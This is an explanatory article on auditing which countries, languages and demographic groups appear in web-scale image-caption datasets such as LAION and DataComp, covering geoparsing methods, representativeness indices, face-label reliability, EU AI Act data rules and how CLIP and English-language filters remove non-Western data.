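Photos scraped from the web seldom come with coordinates, so in *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used captions to audit three large collections of English image-caption pairs: Re-LAION2B-en (a cleaned version of LAION-2B-en), DataComp1B and CC12M. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads, kitchens and beaches, they took up to a million captions from each collection.

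A caption such as "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent" goes through four steps:

1. **Extract.** Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out the main place name, "Ntinda", or answers "no" if there isn't one.
2. **Retrieve.** Software finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a gazetteer (a directory of place names with their countries).
3. **Predict.** Gemini reads the caption again with these candidates and names the country, in this case Uganda.
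4. **Filter.** An image classifier checks whether the photo shows a house. If it shows only the people who live there, for example, the pair is dropped.

Simpler methods make mistakes because place names are ambiguous. "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" may be an animal. The researchers compared several methods on three tests: captions with the names of 57,000 towns inserted, sentences about ten countries with low GDP (the total value of what a country produces), and 5,000 real captions. Each cell gives precision (the share of the method's country labels that were right), then recall (the share of the correct labels that it found).

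| Method | Towns worldwide | Low-GDP countries | Real captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard name tagger | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.76 / 0.57 |
| Geoparsepy, an older place finder | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.67 |
| Gemini alone | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.92 |
| Gemini with the gazetteer | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.93 |

Most of the improvement came from using a modern language model. The gazetteer mainly helped with the worldwide list of towns. The name tagger found only 21% of the correct labels for the low-GDP countries, so an audit that relied on it would have made those countries look even rarer in the data than they are.

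The last step also needed a purpose-built classifier. The researchers paid people to mark whether the subject was visible in about 600 photos per subject, then trained the classifier on most of those photos. It scored 0.88 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

They also considered guessing the country from the photo alone, without the caption. The better of the two location-guessing models they tried named the right country for 40% of the houses and 20% of the kitchens.

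### Which countries the captions name

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images whose captions gave a location. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION2B-en, 15 countries made up 77.2% of the total, and 12 of these were also in the top 15 of the other two collections. Two of the three collections draw on Common Crawl, so some agreement is expected.

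The correlation between a country's GDP and its number of images was 0.82, so countries with larger economies tended to appear more often. Basu and colleagues interpret this as wealthier countries appearing more often, but a country can have a large economy and a low average income, as India does. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation was only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population.

The caption counts are only weakly linked to population, which gives little support to the idea that populous countries got higher ratings in the 27-country survey of generated images because they supply more of the training photos. However, the caption counts cover many more countries than the survey did.

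Caption language made a large difference. The researchers also examined captions in other languages from the same family of datasets, after translating them into English by machine:

| Continent | English | Spanish | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
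| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Developers can therefore find a much higher concentration of photos of South America by including Spanish captions. But Africa's share was low in every language the researchers examined, and none of those languages was African.

All these percentages exclude captions that name no place, which made up 55.1% of captions in Re-LAION2B-en. Captions of ordinary interiors omitted the place most often, with 83.0% of kitchen captions naming none, compared with 16.8% of hotel captions. People probably name a place when it is unusual for their readers or when they are selling something there. An American who posts a photo of her kitchen has little reason to write "American kitchen", so the true American share could be higher than these percentages.

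Country rankings also depend on which captions are counted. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), a later audit of places in captions, puts Iceland first in CC12M with 10.24%, just ahead of the United States with 9.99%. Basu and colleagues had found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top of the same collection, but they counted only captions that contained one of their 20 subjects, which may explain part of the difference. The later audit suggests that repeated content or a few prolific websites may have inflated some countries' shares, so it is worth reading a sample of the captions before trusting a ranking.

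### More photos do not always mean more variety

A country can have many photos that all look alike. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and 100 if 100 images have nothing in common. The average score in Re-LAION2B-en was 9.2. Shops were the most varied subject, at 16.4, and kitchens and bedrooms were the least varied, at 4.6.

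Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.54. It ranged from 0.93 for valleys to 0.25 for apartments. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of its photos showed mountains, bridges and scenic views.

The score depends on CLIP to determine which images are similar. CLIP recognizes African objects less reliably than European ones. It may also be worse at telling African objects apart, which would make the score understate the variety of African photos.

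The researchers then generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION-2B-en, using prompts such as "photo of a car in India". Real photos of the same subjects and countries were 2.7 times as varied. The generated Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while the real photos showed many kinds of car. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since real captions often contain more detail. But the model also appears to produce less varied images than the photos it was trained on, so a stereotyped image doesn't prove that the training photos were equally stereotyped. Adding more photos of Indian cars might not fix this loss of variety.

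### Scoring a dataset against a population

To say that a country has too few photos, an auditor needs a figure for how many it should have. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a single score for how closely a sample matches a reference population. They designed it for surveys and suggest using it for training data too:

GRI = 1 − ½ × (sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all groups)

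Here pᵢ is a group's share of the data and qᵢ is its share of the reference population. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two have no groups in common. The halving corrects for double counting, since each extra percentage point in one group is a point missing from another.

The English captions in Re-LAION2B-en are one example. The population shares below are continent totals of the United Nations figures that Dunn and Adams list by region. The Middle East counts as Asia, and Central America and the Caribbean count as North America.

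| Continent | Captions | Population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 7.7% | +35.1 |
| Europe | 30.8% | 10.1% | +20.7 |
| Asia | 16.7% | 61.2% | −44.5 |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.0% | +3.4 |
| Africa | 3.7% | 14.5% | −10.8 |
| South America | 1.6% | 5.7% | −4.1 |

The absolute differences add up to 118.6 points. Half of that is 59.3, so the index is 1 − 0.593, or about 0.41. About 59% of the captions would have to come from a different continent for their distribution to match that of the world's population. Asia accounts for most of the shortfall, although discussions of missing data often focus on Africa.

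Those population figures date from when the world had 7.35 billion people. Africa's share has since grown to nearly 19%, and with current UN shares the index falls to about 0.39. On Hadfield and Konya's suggested scale, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and lower ones are "poor". The number is more useful than the label, because updating the population figures is enough to change the label.

Index scores are comparable only if they group people the same way, because splitting groups more finely can lower a score but never raise it. Across seven rounds of an online survey, with about 1,000 people in each, the average score was 0.83 when people were grouped by continent, 0.60 by country, and 0.34 by country, gender and age together.

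Grouping countries broadly can also give misleading results. By the same calculation, the Hindi captions score 0.68 by continent, well above the English ones, because 92.6% of the Hindi captions refer to Asia, where most people live. But they are mostly about India, which has less than a fifth of the world's people, so a comparison by country would give them a much lower score.

One fix is to give more weight to captions from under-represented places. Hadfield and Konya use the design effect, the sum of qᵢ²/pᵢ over all groups, to measure how much precision this weighting loses in surveys. For the English captions it is about 3, so a weighted average would be only as precise as one from a balanced sample a third of the size. The equivalent in training would be to show the model each African photo about four times as often, which would repeat the same houses without adding new ones.

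### Is world population the right reference?

World population is a reasonable starting point for judging the data behind an image generator offered in nearly every country, since it counts each person equally. It is less suitable for a more local product. A dataset that perfectly matched world population would be about 1% German, which is of little use to a company building a driving system for Germany.

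The expected users of a product are usually a better reference. For a Spanish-language assistant, those users are Spanish speakers, most of whom live in Latin America. Europe is therefore overrepresented in the Spanish captions, at 40.9%, even though they look diverse compared with the English ones.

For some image data, it makes sense to compare each country's share with how much it has of the thing pictured, instead of with its population. Basu and colleagues compared the captions for eight subjects with real-world figures, such as each country's coastline length for beaches. They called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real share, and over-represented if it was at least one and a half times its real share. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% were over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented,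 while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

Small groups may need more than their population share of the data. Hadfield and Konya offer a second index that allows for this by setting each group's target in proportion to the square root of its population. In the continent example, Asia's target drops from 61% to 37% and South America's doubles to about 11%. Against these targets, the English captions score 0.55.

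A reference population based on current customers can underrepresent countries where the product works badly, even though it is convenient because companies already have the figures. If a product works badly in Nigeria, few Nigerians will use it, and a dataset that matches its customers will contain little from Nigeria. A company that wants to expand there has to include Nigerians in the reference population before they become customers.

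## Measuring which people appear in training data

Web photos rarely come with their subjects' age, gender or ethnicity, so auditors have to find the people in the pictures and classify them by appearance. A place name in the caption is not enough to establish who is in the photo, since a London street scene may include people from Nigeria or Poland, or no people.

### Labeling 200 million people

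Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured which people appear in an entire web-scale collection. LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, and developers have trained open versions of CLIP on it. The researchers used a copy collected in September 2022, which had 376 million pairs because some of the original links had stopped working.

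A detection program drew 277 million boxes around what it identified as people. The researchers set it to accept doubtful cases because they preferred false alarms to missed people. When an annotator checked 200 images, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the program had missed someone. The researchers dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

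There were too many boxes to label by hand, so the researchers used three existing models that accept both images and text. Each model labeled the same 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the three models had labeled the same way, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier. That classifier then labeled the whole collection.

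For race they used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched the captions for countries and terms related to each category, took a million images per category, and again kept only the boxes on which all three models agreed.

On examples held back from training, the gender classifier matched the three models' shared label 97.2% of the time, and the race classifier did so 87.4% of the time. Both classifiers would probably do worse on ordinary web photos, because the researchers had removed most of the images that the models labeled differently. On two other datasets with gender labels, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

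### How reliable the race labels are

Two people also labeled 648 of the images. They never chose "female" where the classifier had chosen "male", or the reverse, though they sometimes chose "unclear" where it had apparently guessed from clothing. Race was much harder. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

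A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people scored 0.654 with each other and an average of 0.638 with the classifier. If all eight labels (seven groups and "unclear") were equally common, 0.654 would mean the two people chose the same label about 70% of the time. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

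The classifier therefore agrees with a person nearly as well as a second person would, but its counts for small groups are still unreliable. Suppose 28% of the boxes show White people and the classifier mislabels 3% of those boxes as Middle Eastern. This adds almost one percentage point to a group whose true share might be only 2%.

Even if annotators agreed more often, their labels would still record appearance rather than identity, because nobody asked the people in the photos how they describe themselves. The categories also mix skin color, ancestry and region. A count by race cannot replace a count by country, since appearance is a poor guide to where someone lives. A Black man may live in Atlanta and a White woman in Buenos Aires.

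### Who appears, and with which words

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes, so White people made up more than half of those with a race label.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". For each group they calculated:

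relative change = (group's share of images with crime words / group's share of all images) − 1

| Perceived group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The Middle Eastern share of these images was thus about three times the share in the whole collection. Most photos of Middle Eastern people may still have captions unrelated to crime. The word list includes "prosecution", "suspect" and "battery", so a matching caption does not necessarily accuse the person shown, who could be a lawyer, a victim or someone selling batteries.

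The race classifier may also have inflated the figure. It learned "Middle Eastern" from photos whose captions mentioned related countries, and many of those were presumably news photos, so it might apply the label more readily to a man in a scene of conflict. Even so, labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large, and the tone of the captions also suggests that it is at least partly real. Among captions that weren't neutral, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest proportion of any racial group.

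### How well the data predicts gender bias

With these labels, the researchers could compare the collection with models trained on it. They used more than 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images that had it in their captions and showed only men or only women, then calculated the share that showed women.

CLIP turns words and pictures into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. The researchers measured its bias for each word as:

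bias = (average similarity to photos of women − average similarity to photos of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

The researchers gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aimed for 100 usable images per word, and counted how many showed women.

Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict each model's bias from the share of women in the data. R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 for one CLIP model, depending on which photos of men and women they used. It was 0.63 and 0.64 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. They summarize this as the data predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

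R² measures how well the training data predicts which words lean toward men or women, so an R² of 60–70% does not mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias. R² can be high even if the model exaggerates every lean. For example, suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three words, and in 5%, 50% and 95% of the generated ones. The R² is 1, but the gap between the first word and the last has grown from 40 percentage points to 90.

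Some of the remaining 30–40% may also come from the data rather than the model, through indirect associations in which a word has no strong lean itself but often appears with another that does. Using curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three points.

The Stable Diffusion result also shows that the fit reveals little about any particular dataset. The developers had trained those versions on parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection, but the counts from LAION-400M predicted the versions' bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The gender imbalance in pictures of nurses and plumbers is probably similar across the web. The result is good evidence that gender bias in these models follows the pattern of web data, but showing that the data causes the bias would require changing the data and training the model again.

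The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not White. Culture is even harder to measure this way, because the method counts characteristics of each person inside a box drawn on a photo, which excludes things like marriage customs and attitudes to elders.

In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of gender classifier on two existing face collections, UTKFace and FairFace, and on a new one with more even numbers for each combination of age, race and gender. The classifier trained on FairFace recognized 84.5% of East Asian women as women but only 65.0% of Black women. With the new collection, the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%. The gap narrowed about two-thirds because results improved for Black women and one-third because they worsened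 for East Asian women.

This supports a causal effect of the training data, but the classifiers may have been tested on different photos, because the researchers split each collection into its own training and test sets. The paper is also inconsistent about Southeast Asian faces, which the text describes as missing from both older collections, although a table reports results for them.

### Auditing a face dataset with a small sample

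Most auditors can label a random sample of photos instead of the whole collection. If a group appears in 10% of the photos, a random sample of 1,000 can estimate that share to within about two percentage points 95% of the time, whether the collection has 100,000 photos or 200 million. With a sample of 100, the margin is about six points. Automatic labels are mainly useful for rare groups, or for combinations such as older Black women, because a small sample may include only a few of them.

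*Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) combines the two approaches. People label between 100 and 1,000 faces, a classifier labels the rest, and statistical tests then compare the totals with a target. The researchers tried this on 10,000 computer-generated faces and on 1,500 photos from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. They classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by its reaction to the sun. The annotators had so much trouble telling types III and IV apart that the researchers merged them.

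The skin classifier was right for 76% of the generated faces and for at most 65% of the celebrities. An ordinary statistical test would treat all its labels as correct. To allow for mistakes, the researchers replace a random part of the automatic labels, equal to the classifier's error rate, with labels drawn from the target distribution. On average this gives:

adjusted share = accuracy × predicted share + (1 − accuracy) × target share

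If a group's target share is 15% and a classifier with 80% accuracy measures 5%, the adjusted share is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. The adjustment always moves the result toward the target, which makes the test more lenient. Of 135 comparisons, 20 showed no significant difference with the adjustment, compared with 6 without it.

In a separate test comparing men with women, the correction changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them toward leniency. Lafargue and colleagues accept this because they do not want false alarms to put companies off auditing. But a less accurate classifier makes a dataset more likely to pass. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, and the classifier's accuracy belongs in the report.

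The audit also found differences between women and men that overall totals would not show. The company that produced the generated faces had aimed for nearly equal numbers from four ethnic groups, but among these faces, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest. In CelebA, 73% of the women appeared to be in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

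### When demographic records are incomplete

More than half of the boxes in LAION-400M have no race label. The White share of all boxes could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if none of the unlabeled people are White, to about 80%, if all of them are. If the classifier marks Latino faces "unclear" more often than Black ones, the published shares will be skewed even if every race label it assigns is correct.

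Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine things that an audit should disclose:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every bias-reduction method considered; the rule for choosing one; any methods that gave identical predictions |
| How much weight can the result bear? | How much it varies between reruns; how many records lack a label; whether some groups lack labels more often |
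| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combined groups, such as Black women; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is, and how often it changes |

Tomar hid race and sex labels in US census data and let an automated procedure recommend one of five methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed in 53.8%, so the 37.3% figure does not by itself show that missing labels cause serious damage. The reruns also drew different samples of records, so the 53.8% reflects sampling differences as well as randomness in the software.

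Tomar did not test the list on images, and some items apply only when an audit recommends a method. But the number of unlabeled people and the groups they probably belong to matter just as much for photos. New York City already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to include the number of people whose group is unknown.

### Equal shares, the population or the people affected

Even when an audit counts everyone correctly, people can dispute its conclusion because they disagree about what the target proportions should be. Bahiru and colleagues aim for equal shares of every combination of age, race and gender. Lafargue and colleagues aim for equal shares by gender, but use the world population's distribution for age and skin type.

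Equal shares and population shares are nearly the same for gender but can differ widely for skin type. The lightest Fitzpatrick type accounts for roughly 2–5% of the world's population, so equal shares for all six types would give it 17%, more than three times its real share. An equal-shares rule intended to correct a Western skew could therefore require more very pale faces.

A comparison of image generators shows that the choice of target can determine which product looks best. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, an American place or a surname. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each model, used Google's Gemini to classify each person's apparent race, and compared the results with US census data for that occupation, place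 or name. Their distance measure is 1 minus the Global Representativeness Index, so 0 is a perfect match.

Flux Schnell averaged 0.310 and Google's Imagen 4 Fast 0.312, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 was furthest from the census, at 0.452. But Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones, and it showed many more Asian people, which Mucher and colleagues note is closer to the world's population. The "worst" of the three for an American school might be the best for a global product. (The figures for Hispanic people are unreliable, because the human checkers and Gemini often disagreed about who belonged in that category.)

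A buyer may not want even a perfect match with the census. About 5% of American lawyers are Black. A generator that showed five Black lawyers in every hundred would be accurate, but it would also repeat the result of past exclusion to every child who asked for a picture of a lawyer. Equal shares for the study's four main racial categories would raise the number to 25. Both numbers would be far too low for a school in Nairobi. Mucher and colleagues do not choose a target, but they argue that schools and other buyers should choose one openly, after looking at the measurements.

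In some cases, the purpose of the data determines what mix of people it should contain. Equal numbers from each group make sense in a test set, because the precision of a group's error rate depends on how many of its members the developers tested. For training data, as with countries, the best guide is usually the population the product will be used on. How an image generator should depict lawyers is a choice about values that can't be settled by an audit.

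### Datasheets and the EU's rules

Buyers can check a developer's choice of target only if the developer writes it down. In 2021 Gebru and colleagues proposed doing this in a datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset and explains why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labeled the data, and which uses it suits. For a face collection, a useful datasheet would give the source of the photos, the share of each group, who assigned the labels and how often they disagreed. A company in Brazil can learn from a datasheet that a collection consists mostly of young celebrities, although the datasheet does not make the data more balanced.

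The European Union's AI Act will require similar records for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's current text of *Article 10* requires developers to examine where their data came from, how they prepared it, what they assume it measures, and which gaps or biases it has. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

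The article also requires the data to suit the people "in relation to whom" the system is intended to be used. For a hiring tool, those are the applicants, not the recruiters who operate it. The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. A developer who trained a hiring tool only on American résumés would probably struggle to justify selling it in Portugal. But the article sets no percentages, and most general chatbots and image generators fall outside the high-risk category it applies to.

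These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

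The same amendment makes it easier to collect the labels that audits need. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive matters. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias, and the amendment extends this exception to other AI developers and to organizations that use AI. They may use the data only if alternatives such as synthetic or anonymized data would not work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They may not pass it to other parties, which could make it hard for outside auditors to check their results.

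## How quality filters and English-only selection remove non-Western data

A datasheet describes the data a developer kept, which may be a small part of what the developer collected. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the creators of LAION-5B started with about 50 billion image-caption pairs and discarded nine in ten. LAION-400M had also been filtered before Girrbach and colleagues counted the people in it, so their counts cannot show who was in the discarded pairs.

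Developers filter training data because many web pages are spam or lists of product codes, and many images have no useful caption. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22.1% of images have no text description, and 10.9% of existing descriptions are uninformative, such as "blank". But these filters can also remove good pages and photos, and they may remove a larger share of them from some countries than from others.

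### How a small difference in scores becomes a large one

A filter gives each item a score, and the developer discards everything below a threshold. For image-caption pairs, the usual scorer is CLIP, which compares its list of numbers for the image, x, with its list for the caption, y:

score = (sum of xᵢ × yᵢ over all positions) / (length of x × length of y)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In DataComp, a benchmark for building image-caption datasets, the standard threshold keeps the top 30% of pairs, those scoring at least 0.243 with the larger version of CLIP. Developers choose such thresholds by training models on the filtered data and testing them, often on ImageNet. A test with few photos from Pakistan can therefore affect how many Pakistani photos stay in the training data.

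Suppose a filter scores web pages, and group B supplies 10% of the pages before filtering. Group A's pages average 50 points and group B's average 45, with each group's scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The scores overlap so much that a random page from group B outscores a random page from group A 36% of the time.

| Threshold | Group A pages kept | Group B pages kept | Group B's share of what remains |
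|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.1% |
| 55 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 5.4% |
| 65 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

A threshold of 55 keeps about 29% of all pages, a share similar to DataComp's. Because group B pages score five points lower on average, they are half as likely to be kept as group A pages. This gap appears even without a rule about countries, and stricter thresholds widen it.

### Which websites text filters remove

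In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters that developers have used to prepare text for language models. To find out whose pages the filters removed, they collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used software to extract the owner's occupation and location from that page. They then ran the filters on another page from each site. The software found a country for 63% of the sites, and a hand check of 200 pages found these labels to be 91% accurate.

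Five of the filters score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to, and they mostly sort pages by topic. One, modeled on the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, uses Wikipedia, Reddit links and books as its reference. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, they lost 33% of those from home inspectors' sites. When they kept only the top 10%, they kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A clear, accurate page about inspecting a roof may score badly because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia or a newspaper.

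Another filter applies fixed rules, such as a minimum length of 50 words. It removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe and North America. But it also removed 26% of pages from Central Asia, so the removal rate was not higher for every non-Western region.

The other four filters, which estimate whether a page is in English, showed the clearest regional gap. One of them, CLD2, removed Eastern Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones, even though the study included only pages that a different program had already identified as probably English. Lucy and colleagues found that some pages scored low because they contained foreign names, which led the filters to mistake English text for another language, and others because they mixed languages. For example, a filter can remove a Taiwanese company's whole page because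 it repeats the English text in Chinese.

Part of the gap comes from the sites' topics. In Eastern Asia, 29.2% of sites fell into a single topic, with words such as "quality", "equipment" and "production", and pages on that topic tended to score low everywhere. After the researchers accounted for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language filters. For the filters based on reference collections, topic usually mattered more than region. The researchers found no reliable link between a country's GDP and its scores, since the weak correlations disappeared when they left out China.

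These differences are modest compared with the effect of selecting only English text, which excluded websites written entirely in other languages, such as Indonesian or Amharic, before any of the ten filters was applied.

### Which image-caption pairs a CLIP filter removes

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's standard filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared the share it kept from each group. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and the filter kept 48% of those. Since it keeps 30% of pairs overall, it must have kept only about 20% of the captions in other languages, raising English's share of the data to about 57%.

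The filter favors English without an explicit rule, because CLIP was trained on English captions. It is poor at matching a Thai caption to its photo, so it gives the pair a low score even if the caption is perfect. The country domains with the highest pass rates were mostly Western, and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western, based on an existing list of "Rich West" countries. This gap was smaller and did not always appear when the researchers compared only English captions, so language explains a good part of it.

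They also checked whether the filter changed the balance of men and women. Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 images with exactly one face. Among these, images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Women's share fell from about 41% to 38%, although the pass rates for images of men and women differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which groups that are already rare in the raw data lose a larger share of their data. The pattern also held by age: among the youngest faces, girls outnumbered boys and passed the filter more often, while from age 20, men outnumbered women and passed more often.

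This pattern does not hold for race. White faces made up 66.8% of the images but passed the filter less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often. The race labels are rough because the researchers assigned them by using CLIP to compare each face with reference photos.

Differences in pass rates do not prove that the filter treats equally good pairs differently, because websites in some countries may have worse captions. Stock-photo websites had some of the highest rates, probably because sellers write accurate captions to help buyers find their pictures. The audit also does not show whether the missing pairs would have made a model better, which researchers can only learn by training models with and without them.

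### Training with and without the English-only rule

Working at Google DeepMind, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, on three versions of the same web collection of image-caption pairs for *No Filter*. The first version had only the pairs with English captions. The second, "global" version had pairs in all languages. The third had the same global pairs, with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each version to see how much the results varied by chance.

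| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five non-Western languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding the right caption for a photo) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

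The English-only models came last on the four international tests and first on ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests made up largely of Western photos. A developer who checked only the standard tests would therefore choose English-only data and miss the worse results on the international tests. One English-only model identified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

Because the researchers changed only the data, these differences are evidence that the data caused them. Translated global data added 5.6 percentage points on landmarks but only 1.4 on Dollar Street and 1.0 on GeoDE. Without translation, the gains on those last two tests were too small to distinguish from chance. The tests use English labels, which puts a model trained in many languages at a disadvantage.

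Training on translated global data raised average accuracy on Dollar Street only slightly, but the gain was larger for poor households. The English-only model recognized 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. The translated data narrowed that gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy fell for North America and Europe and rose for Africa and South America.

A test in many languages might not have revealed any of this. Pouget and colleagues also tested the three kinds of model on Crossmodal-3600, a set of photos from places where people speak 36 languages. With English captions, the models did about equally well. Tourists had probably taken most of the photos from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 photos from the Arab world showed cars.

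### Choosing how much English to use

A developer does not have to choose between the English-only and global versions. Pouget and colleagues also trained models on both, either one after the other or mixed together:

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated global data, then English for the last sixth of training | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Half English-only data, half translated global data | 48.3% | 69.7% |
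| Translated global data only | 49.5% | 68.2% |

Finishing training on English data restored the ImageNet score but kept only about a third of the gain on landmarks. The even mix kept about four-fifths of the gain and lost 0.7 points on ImageNet, which seems better for a product with users in many countries. But a company that already has a trained model would have to start again to change the mix, which the researchers estimate costs more than 12 times as much as a short period of extra training.

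Models trained on English data first and global data last had a worse trade-off between the two tests than models trained in the reverse order, so adding global data at the end does not fully substitute for including it from the beginning.

### When foreign captions improve English tests

In *No Filter*, models trained on more global data scored lower on Western tests. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) found that more global data raised scores on Western tests. They translated every caption in DataComp's pool of 128 million image-caption pairs into English, since only about a third were in English already. They then filtered the pool again with a model similar to CLIP and trained new models on what remained.

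| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| All original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| All captions translated, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
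| Second and fourth sets combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translation helped only when it came before filtering. When the researchers filtered first and translated afterwards, every score fell, probably because automatic translation garbles some captions. When they translated first, pairs from other languages replaced English pairs as the majority of the filtered data, and about a third of the images changed. The filter had been rejecting many of the newly included photos because of their captions' language, which supports the language explanation for the gaps in the DataComp audit.

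In a comparison that kept the top 30% of each version of the data, accuracy on GeoDE rose by 5.5 points for Africa, the largest gain of any region, followed by Europe. African languages supplied very little of the data, so photos of Africa alone are unlikely to explain Africa's gain. Photos from many other places may have taught the model to rely less on typical Western surroundings.

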